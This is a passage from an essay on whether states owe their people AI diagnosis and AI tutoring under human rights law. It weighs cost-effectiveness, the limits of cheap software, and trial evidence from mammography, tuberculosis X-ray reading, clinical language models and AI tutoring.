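| Cost of one reading | People screened | People screened, with treatment in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $6 (radiologist) | 1,000,000 | 769,000 |
| $1 (AI) | 2,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
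| $0.01 (AI) | 2,494,000 | 1,427,000 |
| Free | 2,500,000 | 1,429,000 |

Cutting the price of a reading from $6 to $1 doubles the number of people screened. A further hundredfold cut raises that number by only a quarter. Cuts beyond that add almost nothing, because nearly all the money then goes on taking images. If the budget also has to cover treatment, even free readings do not double coverage.

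Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI replaces a share *s* of the total cost, it can multiply coverage by at most 1 / (1 − *s*). Reading makes up 60 per cent of the cost of screening here, so the maximum is 2.5 times. If reading made up 10 per cent, even free software would let the ministry screen only 11 per cent more people. A tenfold fall in the price of AI is therefore little guide to how much more a state owes unless we also know what share of the total cost AI replaces.

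The formula also assumes that the ministry saves the $6. If its radiologists are on salary, the ministry still pays them the same amount but frees up their time, which they could spend on scans the software cannot read.

### When money is not the limit

So far the example has assumed that the ministry can buy as much of everything as it can afford. Suppose instead that the country has only 50 radiologists available for screening, and each can read 12,000 images a year. Together they can read 600,000 images a year, however much money is left over. The country also has 300 X-ray machines, which can each take 5,000 images a year, or 1,500,000 in all.

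Software at $1 a reading would now raise coverage from 600,000 to 1,500,000 people. This is a larger proportional gain than the budget alone suggested, because the software replaces the step that limited screening. A further price drop to one cent would not by itself add any patients, since every machine is already in use. At $1 a reading, screening 1,500,000 people costs $7.5 million, which leaves the ministry $2.5 million for more machines or for treating the people it finds. Its duty to make effective use of resources now applies mainly to that money.

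Elsewhere, once there are enough radiologists, the next shortage may be electricity. In 2023 about 666 million people had no electricity at home, roughly 565 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to UN agencies and the World Bank. A joint report by WHO, the World Bank and two energy bodies estimated in 2023 that health facilities with unreliable power, or none, served close to a billion people in poorer countries. About half the facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had unreliable power.

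Internet access is even more unequal. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In high-income countries, 94 per cent of people used the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. Worldwide, the figures were 85 per cent in cities and 58 per cent in the countryside. UNESCO reported in 2023 that 40 per cent of primary schools had an internet connection and that one in four had no electricity.

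A poor connection matters more for some services than for others. Some X-ray software runs on a laptop beside the machine, so a clinic that has power can use it without the internet. A tutoring system that runs in a distant data centre needs a connection for as long as a child is using it.

Software also cannot give injections or follow up patients who stop taking their tablets. WHO expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. If screening doubles the number of tuberculosis patients a clinic knows about, its nurses have twice as many to treat.

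### Is it worth the money?

A ministry has to compare screening with everything else it could buy. Health economists do this by dividing the extra cost of a service by the extra health it produces, often measured in years of healthy life. They then compare the result with a threshold, the most the health system is willing to pay for one such year.

In the illustrative programme, screening 100 people with a radiologist and treating the one who is ill costs $1,300. If treatment saves five years of healthy life, each healthy year costs $260. If AI does each reading for $1 and finds the same cases, the cost falls to $160 per healthy year. A country with a threshold of $200 per healthy year would reject the first programme and accept the second. A threshold can therefore give a fairly definite answer to when a cheaper technology becomes something the state should provide.

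Choosing the threshold is difficult. For years, many analysts followed a rule associated with WHO, which counted an extra healthy year as good value if it cost less than three times a country's annual income per person, and as very good value if it cost less than one times that income. Most poor countries could not afford everything that passed, and in 2016 WHO staff advised against basing decisions on the rule alone. The main alternative sets the threshold at what the health system already pays for an extra healthy year. Economists at the University of York estimated that in Malawi this was at most about half of annual income per person.

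A threshold that is too high does harm, because the money for a new service comes out of existing ones. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England long accepted treatments at £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life. The York economists estimated in 2015 that the NHS was producing each one for about £13,000, so paying £30,000 for a new drug could mean that other patients lost more health than its recipients gained. In December 2025 the British government nevertheless agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000, as part of a medicine-pricing deal with the United States.

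Some human rights advocates object to the whole method. They argue that a right belongs to each person, and that a state should not refuse someone treatment because the same money would produce a larger total benefit elsewhere. Adding up benefits can also give results that hardly anyone would defend. When the US state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness in 1990, it placed capping an exposed tooth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman if untreated. Disabled people also object that if a year with a disability counts as less than a full year, extending a disabled person's life appears to be worth less. The US government rejected a revised version of Oregon's list in 1992 partly for this reason.

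Defenders reply that patients who lose out when money goes elsewhere have rights too, even though nobody can identify them. The Covenant partly supports this argument because it requires effective use of resources. Health systems can also adjust the method. Since 2022, the English institute has given up to 1.7 times the normal weight to benefits for people with the most severe conditions.

Cost-effectiveness seems well suited to comparing two ways of meeting the same claim, such as a radiologist and a piece of software. It is much less suitable for deciding whose claim counts, especially where people cost more to reach. Suppose the image costs $12 in remote districts instead of $4. Even with AI at $1, a healthy year there costs $320, well above the $200 threshold, so a ministry that assessed each district separately would screen the towns and leave out the remote districts. But if a fifth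 of the population lives in those districts, a single national programme costs an average of $192 per healthy year and meets the threshold. The ban on discrimination gives the ministry a strong reason to assess the programme nationally.

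## Do states owe their people AI diagnosis?

A screening programme can be good value for money without anyone having a right to it. Prince and colleagues make the fullest case that people can have such a right. They argue that the right to health may oblige states to allow medical AI and, where they can afford it, to pay for it.

### The argument from the right to health

Prince and colleagues distinguish efficient AI from novel AI. Efficient AI does existing work faster or more cheaply, for example by reading scans or deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Novel AI does something no other method can, and their main example of it is precision medicine, which uses a patient's genetic and other data to predict how a disease will develop and which treatment will work.

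The argument starts from the "highest attainable" standard of health. Medicine's progress raises what is attainable, so the threshold of care that states owe can rise too. For example, no child could have claimed a measles vaccine before 1963, because none existed. Measles vaccination is now cheap and clearly works, and a state that could provide it but did not would violate children's right to health. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool if it improves care or access to a similar degree at a reasonable cost.

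Prince and colleagues conclude that a state must not restrict medical AI unnecessarily and must invest in it when it can reasonably afford to. Both duties apply only if the tool brings real benefits, and the state must weigh its use against privacy and other rights. A state that can achieve as much by other means may choose those instead. The duties don't give anyone a right to a particular product, just as a right to pain relief is not a right to Panadol.

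Ho (2023), in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from the right to science, inferring that states should give safe and effective medical devices priority in their national health plans. This goes further than the general comment of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which expressly gave such priority only to generic medicines. One of Ho's examples is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, authorised in the United States in 2018, the first there to need no clinician to interpret the image. Because some devices keep learning after approval, Ho wants regulators to continue supervising them, with patients and health workers taking part.

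Enrique Santamaría Echeverría is more cautious in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Health* (2023). As Prince and colleagues summarise it, Echeverría surveys many useful tools but warns that inaccuracy, unexplainable results and threats to privacy could undermine the right to health. They reply that good regulation can deal with most of these problems, and that existing care is also inaccurate and biased. Their reply is fair where someone has measured the inaccuracy and bias of both AI and existing care, but it is weaker in a country with no working regulator.

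The first duty costs little, so it applies to poor states as well as rich ones. Prince and colleagues apply it mainly to the European Union's AI Act. They object that the Act sorts systems by risk and gives no weight to what patients lose if strict rules keep a good tool off the market. This objection seems overstated for diagnosis. The Act does not ban diagnostic software, and developers must also comply with the EU's medical device rules, as van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights*. Those rules do weigh a device's benefits against its risks. A rule that only radiologists may sign X-ray reports would be a clearer case of needless restriction in a country where all the radiologists work in two cities.

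The second duty depends on what a tool saves or adds, and the evidence Prince and colleagues cite on this is uneven. It includes a projection that AI could save hospitals 5 to 10 per cent of their costs. It also includes a study in which radiology software returned 791 per cent on the investment over five years, mainly by saving radiologists' time, but a district without a radiologist has no such time to save. For novel AI, one of their examples is a 2008 study of a single client with dementia who regained continence and wandered half as much at night in a "smart home".

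### Does the minimum core move?

Prince and colleagues say that the minimum core itself changes as better care becomes feasible. This is their most ambitious legal claim, because on the strict reading a state cannot excuse a breach of the core by saying it is too poor to comply. But the only core duties they name are to prevent discrimination in health care and to have a national health plan. A new diagnostic tool may change what a good plan contains, but it does not add a duty to provide the tool. The Committee's own list is longer, but only its item on essential drugs clearly changes as medicine advances.

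The history of vaccines supports a narrower claim. Prince and colleagues ask when vaccines went from being merely recommended to being a basic right, but give no date. Based on the Committee's published interpretations, a reasonable answer is 2000, when it listed immunisation against the major infectious diseases among the duties comparable in priority to the core ones. By then, WHO had been running a worldwide childhood immunisation programme for 26 years. Vaccines worked and were cheap long before the Committee gave them that status, and it has made no such decision about diagnostic software.

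So when the software becomes cheap, the core stays the same, but the state can achieve more with its resources. This result is weaker than the one Prince and colleagues want, but it needs no new decision in Geneva, because the duty to use resources effectively already covers any tool that works.

Prince and colleagues also hold that the standard of health is the same everywhere, including in poor countries and the countryside, although what each state must do depends on its means. These claims are compatible if the standard is a goal, because two countries can aim at the same level of health and owe different steps towards it this year. The Committee, however, tied "highest attainable" partly to a state's resources. I think Prince and colleagues have the better view, because otherwise a very poor country could offer very poor care and count as having fully realized its people's right. But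 their own benchmark, care that enables each person to reach the modern average lifespan, is hard to use because they don't say which country's average they mean.

### AI in breast screening

The best evidence that AI can improve a screening programme comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that method or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

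*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent both with and without AI, based on an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

Because finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance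 to accept AI if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher, and the interval's upper end of 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. This figure needs some care. With AI it is roughly

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 per cent

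Detecting a cancer that would never have harmed anyone counts as a success in this formula. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent.

Doctors call the detection of such harmless disease overdiagnosis. It leads to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. In MASAI, AI support led to 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 1.2 would presumably have been found later, but two years is too short to tell how many never would have. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is supposed to find such cancers, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm.

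A state with an established programme and too few radiologists now has a strong reason to act. Because it has a duty to use resources effectively, it should have to explain why it still pays two people to read every image. Germany also uses two readers and is short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

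A state could answer that the result comes from one trial of one AI system in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading mammograms alone and found an average accuracy of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in a new setting, the figure could plausibly lie between 0.73 and 0.96. A health service should therefore test the software on its own patients before relying on it. The need for this test justifies a delay of perhaps a year or two, but not inaction.

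For a country with hardly any mammography machines, MASAI changes little. The software saved reading time, and a radiologist still looked at every image.

### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, both for screening and for triage (deciding who needs a laboratory test). WHO kept the recommendation in a 2025 guideline. It is conditional, rests on evidence of low certainty, and permits the software without requiring it. Ministries can keep using radiologists if they have enough of them, but where patients wait a month for a report, a ministry can no longer argue that there is no accepted alternative.

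In June 2025 WHO approved six TB-detection software products that had met its standards in independent tests, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice from a patients' organisation. This makes the idea of a right to a class of tools somewhat more definite, because a ministry can now tell which products are good enough. WHO does not recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone the software flags needs a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

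In a trial near Kampala, the software typically gave a result within two minutes, according to *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB*. It can match the sensitivity of human readers, as Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. But the software produces a score, and each programme has to choose the cut-off above which it sends people for a laboratory test. A lower cut-off finds more cases but also sends more healthy people to the laboratory.

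These laboratory tests can cost far more than the readings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* reports that WHO's target for a triage tool is to detect at least 90 per cent of cases and correctly clear at least 70 per cent of healthy people. The table applies those minimums to 10,000 people, assuming that a laboratory test costs $10.

| | General population (0.5% have tuberculosis) | High-risk group, such as prisoners (5% have it) |
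|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 50 | 500 |
| Cases the software flags | 45 | 450 |
| Healthy people it flags | 2,985 | 2,850 |
| Laboratory cost per case found | $673 | $73 |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but each case costs nine times as much to find in the general population. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* gives the proposed cut-off for screening whole populations as 0.5 per cent. A ministry with little money would do better to start with prisons and crowded clinics. Nguyen and colleagues found large differences in the actual cost per case detected among studies from India, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, and developers may charge per image, per machine or for a bundle. WHO names the supply of cheap, accurate tools as the main obstacle to screening on the scale needed.

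A software update can make a carefully chosen cut-off unsuitable. Citro, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the TB response with artificial intelligence and the right to health*, describe a comparison of three successive versions of a popular product, CAD4TB, in rural South Africa. With the cut-off unchanged, the first version would have missed 20.2 per cent of confirmed cases, the second 11.1 per cent and the third 33.3 per cent. A clinic that moved from the second version to the third without choosing a new cut-off would therefore have missed three times as many cases. A duty to provide the software must include a duty to retest it after each significant update.

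### Who gets the worse readings?

The software works less well for some groups, including people with HIV and older people, whose tuberculosis often looks different on an X-ray. It also gives more false alarms for people who have had tuberculosis before or who have chronic lung disease. In southern Africa, where HIV is common, a programme could work least well for the patients who are most likely to die of tuberculosis.

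Citro and colleagues observe that human radiologists also find these groups harder to diagnose, so the useful comparison is between the software and the care each group receives now. Suppose late reports now leave half of each group untreated, and the software finds 90 per cent of cases in most patients and 75 per cent in patients with HIV. Both groups gain from the software, but patients with HIV gain less. Prince and colleagues distinguish this from a case in which the disadvantaged group ends up worse off than before, and they would not give up a large benefit merely because some inequality remains.

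That seems right as a reason not to withhold the software, but it does not justify accepting the gap, because the ban on discrimination applies immediately and there are ways to narrow the gap. The ministry could use a lower cut-off for patients with HIV, or send all of them for a laboratory test whatever the software finds. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that programmes monitor results by group and adjust their cut-offs or procedures. The ministry would need to record which patients have HIV to know whether such adjustments were needed.

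### Language models in the consulting room

Most medical decisions do not involve an image, and large language models might help with many of them. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI published a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians used a program that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and judged that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

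The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Many clinic patients recover anyway, so a real benefit to a few could be hard to detect. The errors the program prevented may also have been mostly minor. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, which is a reason for an independent group to repeat it. Penda also had to coach its clinicians to act on the warnings.

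Two randomized trials in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues illustrate the benefit and the danger. In the first, doctors trained to use AI worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 per cent for those who had only the usual resources. In the second, 44 doctors received advice from a model, but the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice given to half of them. Those doctors diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but doctors may become less likely to notice the ones that remain.

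Written cases are easier to score than real illnesses, and none of these studies has shown that patients live longer or recover sooner. For now, I think the evidence supports a duty to test language models in public clinics more than a duty to buy them. A health ministry that already employs poorly supported clinicians in remote clinics has the most to learn from such a test.

### When should a state offer a test at all?

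The patients in the remote district came to the clinic because they were coughing. A screening programme invites people who feel well, and some of them will be harmed by a test they did not ask for. The state therefore needs a stronger justification for screening than for diagnosing a sick person who asked for help.

James Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, set out ten criteria for screening in a 1968 WHO publication. The disease should be an important problem with a recognisable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be a suitable test that people find acceptable, a treatment that works, the facilities to provide it, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and screening should be ongoing.

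AI can improve the test and reduce its cost, but most of the other criteria concern the disease and the health service. Tuberculosis meets them well, since it is deadly, infectious and usually curable. Screening people without symptoms may be necessary to control it. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, surveys in 33 African and Asian countries found that more than 70 per cent of people with the disease had no symptoms.

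No state owes its people a test that fails the criteria, however cheap it is. Clinics in South Korea offered such a test, an ultrasound scan of the thyroid, for about $30 to $50 as an addition to the national cancer screening programme. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from it had hardly changed. Nearly all of those patients had surgery, and many needed hormone tablets for life. An even cheaper scan read by AI would have made this worse.

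A correct finding is also of little use if the clinic has run out of drugs. Patients learn that they have a stigmatised disease but can't get treatment, although they can at least try to protect their families. A correct result can mislead patients with other illnesses. Citro and colleagues point out that most abnormal X-rays have nothing to do with tuberculosis, and that researchers have done little to test the software on other lung conditions. A patient with lung cancer might hear that the X-ray showed no tuberculosis and assume that all was well.

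More accurate screening does not guarantee better health, either. According to Nguyen and colleagues, there is still little evidence that AI in tuberculosis programmes increases survival or lasting cure. The trial near Kampala comes closer than most to measuring these outcomes because it counts how many people start treatment. It compares screening in busy public places with screening beside a clinic. Both groups use the same software, so the trial will not show whether the software does better than a human reader.

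### Is care below specialist standard owed?

A tool that is less accurate than a specialist can still find more cases if most patients will never see a specialist. Suppose a region has 1,000 tuberculosis patients. Visiting radiologists might reach 200 of them and identify 95 per cent, or 190. Software that reached 900 and identified 90 per cent would find 810.

Prince and colleagues accept slightly worse care if it is still good enough and reaches many more people. They think a state may balance availability, accessibility, acceptability and quality against one another. The Committee's comment on the right to health makes this difficult, because it requires all four together. The two positions are easier to reconcile if quality is treated as a minimum standard. Care must be scientifically and medically appropriate, but a tool can be appropriate for triage without being as good as the best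 radiologist. Wider access does not justify using a tool that falls below the minimum, because an unreliable tool does more harm when more people use it. For tuberculosis, WHO's target of 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity is a sensible minimum.

I doubt that the size of the reduction should decide the matter, as "slightly" suggests. A tool much less accurate than a specialist may be worth having where patients otherwise get nothing. In a city hospital where specialists already read every X-ray promptly, even a small loss of accuracy would need a justification, and a large one could be a retrogressive measure. The tool should be judged by whether patients do better with it than they would under the best alternative the state could afford, which is seldom no service at all. If daily couriers could get images from 700 of the 1,000 patients to a radiologist, the result would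 be 665 diagnoses, which is much closer to 810. The ministry could also combine the two methods by sending only the doubtful images by courier.

Critics worry that this creates one standard for the rich and another for the poor. Prince and colleagues cite Hendrik Kempt, Nils Freyer and Saskia Nagel, who fear that standards of care will differ between communities and even within hospitals. Zachary Daus argues that AI care for remote communities may damage patients' self-respect, particularly if the system is racially biased. Mittelstadt's report for the Council of Europe, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the doctor-patient relationship*, also lists unequal access to high-quality care among the risks of medical AI.

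But care is already unequal. People in the capital see a radiologist, while people in the district wait a month for a report. Withholding the software until everyone could have a radiologist would keep the official standard equal but leave the care unequal. Patients can reasonably feel insulted if their government offers them only a machine, but many would feel more insulted to learn that it had refused them a working test to protect their dignity.

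A more serious danger is that the temporary arrangement becomes permanent. A government with cheap software may stop training radiologists, and people who would have complained about the lack of care may no longer do so. Under the duty of progressive realization, software that falls short of specialist care does not fully realize the right to health, so the state must keep improving the service and should have a plan for doing so. Patients also keep their claim to better care. They should know that software read their X-ray and have a way to reach a doctor when the result does not fit their symptoms.

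On these terms, I think the health ministry owes its patients prompt X-ray reading, and the software too if it has no better affordable way to provide that reading. The disease is curable, WHO has approved several products, and the existing service leaves people untreated. The ministry would still need drugs, laboratory tests and a trial to set the cut-off. If it can afford a licence but not these as well, its first duty is to pay for these. Before deciding, it could also use a tool that Williams (2020) proposed for systematically assessing how a technology affects people's health rights.

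### What Nigeria did

Nigeria has already bought ten portable X-ray machines with CAD4TB software and used them to screen for tuberculosis in hard-to-reach communities in eight states. The programme screened 94,694 people between January and September 2022, according to *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB*. It found one case for every 39 people screened in the north and one for every 37 in the south.

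These yields were good and similar in both halves of the country. On average, about 11 per cent of those screened had results or symptoms that suggested tuberculosis, far fewer than the 30 per cent or so in the table above. That kept laboratory costs down, since the programme needed only four or five tests to find a case, but the programme may also have missed some patients. A programme that tests only people with suspicious results cannot tell how many of the others were ill, so it needs to test a random sample of them periodically.

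The programme also screened children from the age of four, although WHO recommends the software only from 15. Children with tuberculosis often have swollen lymph nodes or faint changes in the lungs, which are harder to see than the cavities common in adults. Developers have also trained most of the software on adults. The programme should have relied on other tests for children under 15, because it had no accepted evidence that a clear result from the software was reliable for them. This holds even though health workers who have brought a machine to a remote village will understandably not want to turn children away.

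At the 2022 rate, each machine would screen about 12,600 people a year. Screening even 1 per cent of Nigeria's roughly 220 million people each year would take about 175 machines, along with staff, laboratory tests and drugs. Nobody could fairly expect the government to provide all of that at once, but once it had shown that the method could find patients, it owed the other 28 states a plan with dates.

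## Do states owe children AI tutoring?

It is harder to say what states owe when AI tutoring becomes cheap than when AI tuberculosis screening does. A laboratory can confirm within days whether the software has found a real case, but schools may need years to find out whether a child has learned something that lasts.

### What article 13 requires

The law on schooling is firmer than the law on health care in one respect, because Article 13 of the Covenant requires primary education to be compulsory and free for everyone. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights called this "an immediate duty of all States parties" in *General Comment No. 13* (1999). Article 14 gives a state that joins the treaty without free primary schooling two years to adopt a detailed plan for it. Secondary education must be generally available, but states may make it free in stages. Higher education must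 be open to everyone "on the basis of capacity".

At every level, education must also be available, accessible, acceptable and adaptable. Availability means enough working schools, with safe water, teaching materials and trained teachers on competitive pay. The Committee mentions computers only as something that some schools will need. Accessibility means that children can reach a school safely, or learn through "modern technology" such as distance learning, and that their families can afford the education. The teaching must be acceptable to students, and sometimes to parents, including in its quality and its fit with their culture. Adaptable education responds to the needs of students in different social and cultural settings.

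Neither article 13 nor the general comment mentions one-to-one tutoring. Adaptability comes closest, because a good tutor adjusts each lesson to the child, but the Committee's example of adaptability is an up-to-date curriculum. Article 13 also commits states to keep improving teachers' material conditions. A government that cut teachers' pay to buy tutoring software would go against the wording of the treaty, even if test scores held up.

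### Could a low price make tutoring part of the right?

Children have a claim to learn. The Committee ties primary education to "basic learning needs", which include literacy, numeracy and problem solving. People whose needs have not been met keep a claim to basic education at any age, even if they finished primary school. In 2022 the World Bank and several UN agencies estimated that about 70 per cent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text. Most of these children were enrolled in school. Children who cannot read a simple text still have an unmet claim to basic education, unlike a fluent reader who would like extra help with algebra.

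Tutoring would help many children, but it has always cost too much to offer to everyone. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with their own tutor scored two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above students in an ordinary class, and asked how schools could achieve this without paying a tutor for every child. Later trials of human tutoring found much smaller gains, typically around 0.3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 62 per cent of the others.

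AI may now come close to a human tutor for some students. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Between two tests, each student spent an hour studying with one of 13 AI tutors, studying with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Students with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and 0.6 points less than those with a human tutor. The researchers considered that last difference small enough to call AI and human tutors equivalent overall, though not on the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, while the market rate for a human tutor was $75 an hour.

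The company Handshake AI ran the study on young adults who had volunteered for an hour of exam practice. But a nine-year-old who has fallen behind needs months of help and may not want it.

For a school, the 7 cents would also be the smallest part of the bill. Suppose a local tutor costs $4 an hour, or $120 per child for 30 hours. An hour with AI costs 7 cents for the model, 20 cents for a share of an adult who supervises 20 children, and 40 cents for the computer, electricity and connection, so 30 hours cost about $20. With $60,000, a ministry could give tutors to 500 children or supervised AI to 3,000. The AI would produce more total learning if each child gained more than a sixth as much as they would from a tutor. But if the software made children learn less, it would harm six times as many children as the tutors could have taught.

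If the price of AI tutoring is low, a state may therefore have to consider it as part of its duty to use resources effectively. But a low price does not make tutoring a minimum core obligation. For education, those obligations include free primary schooling, equal access to public schools and a national strategy. For secondary schools, the Committee reads "every appropriate means" as a call for "varied and innovative approaches". That wording supports trying AI, but a state can innovate in many other ways.

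### Trials where teachers are scarce

The need is greatest where there are too few teachers. UNESCO estimated in 2024 that the world would need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030, about 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

Some of the most encouraging results come from that region. In mid-2024 the World Bank ran a trial of after-school English lessons in Edo State, Nigeria. It involved about 800 students in their first year of senior secondary school, according to Vota (2025). Teachers led them through exercises with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports that after six weeks the students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than a comparison group. As well as English, the test covered AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had little chance to learn. On English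 alone the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, still a good result for six weeks.

The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so nobody can separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra hours and the teacher's attention. A ministry would want to know whether the chatbot itself improved learning, and the study could have tested this by including a group that spent the same time with a teacher and a textbook.

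A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone came closer to doing so, because it took place inside ordinary maths lessons. It involved 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. According to a November 2026 review of research on AI in schools, written for Stanford University by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on goals their teacher set, then discussed the work as a class. Their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with standard teaching. Google helped run the trial of its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

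In Ghana, a maths chatbot called Rori gave hints over WhatsApp to pupils in grades 3 to 9, in two short sessions a week. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* reports a gain of 0.36 in a trial with about 1,000 pupils at eleven schools.

In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, a teacher in the room directed the work, so a ministry cannot tell from either trial what would happen in a village with no teacher, where AI seems most needed. In both countries, students who were already doing well gained more than others. Students must also be able to read to use a typed chatbot, which rules out many of the children with the strongest claim to tutoring. Software that listens and speaks might reach them, but it would need its own trials in the languages they speak at home.

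### Exams without the AI

Students can appear to learn from AI while it does the thinking for them. In a paper published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Others had a version that gave hints written with teachers and held back the answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the hint version raised them by 127 per cent. When everyone then took an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes.

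Students with the hint version did about as well in the exam as those with only books. Its careful design had prevented the harm but produced no measurable extra learning. A government that bought the hint version because of the practice scores would have paid for an improvement that didn't show up in the exam.

Later results are more mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an immediate test, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who had asked ChatGPT for explanations kept most of their advantage. Those who had let it write the essay submitted better work at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write without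 it.

The students had chosen how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked at six experiments in which researchers had steered some students towards help and away from answers. In four of them, those students did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

The largest of the new school trials was disappointing. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 American schools, and gave some of them a maths practice program with an added AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. Students who had the tutor worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. In classes where students had to master each topic before moving on, the AI group did better on one kind of question they had practised, but not on the wider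 test.

Walker and colleagues collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Much of the research took place in universities, and no study had yet shown that the gains last. Students often enjoyed working with AI even when they learned nothing extra.

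*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students in which researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. Over three semesters, the tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams. If the benefit came from the instructors' knowledge of their students, a ministry could not obtain it by buying one product for the whole country.

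### AI that helps the tutor

Children can also benefit from AI they never use. Rose Wang and colleagues tested a program called Tutor CoPilot with 900 human tutors and 1,800 pupils at American schools in poor areas. During online maths sessions, the program suggested what the tutor might say next, such as a question that would lead a child to notice a mistake. The tutor could change or ignore the suggestion. Over two months, pupils' mastery of the lesson topics rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the measure. Pupils of the weaker and less experienced tutors gained most. The program cost about $20 a year per tutor.

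In a British trial, human tutors checked every message from an AI tutor before students saw it. The 165 students, from five secondary schools, worked on an online maths platform, and when they got stuck, either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM helped them. The tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that students who had received the AI's help solved the first problem on the next topic 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for those helped by a human alone. The result is promising, but the sample was small and the researchers did not measure long-term learning.

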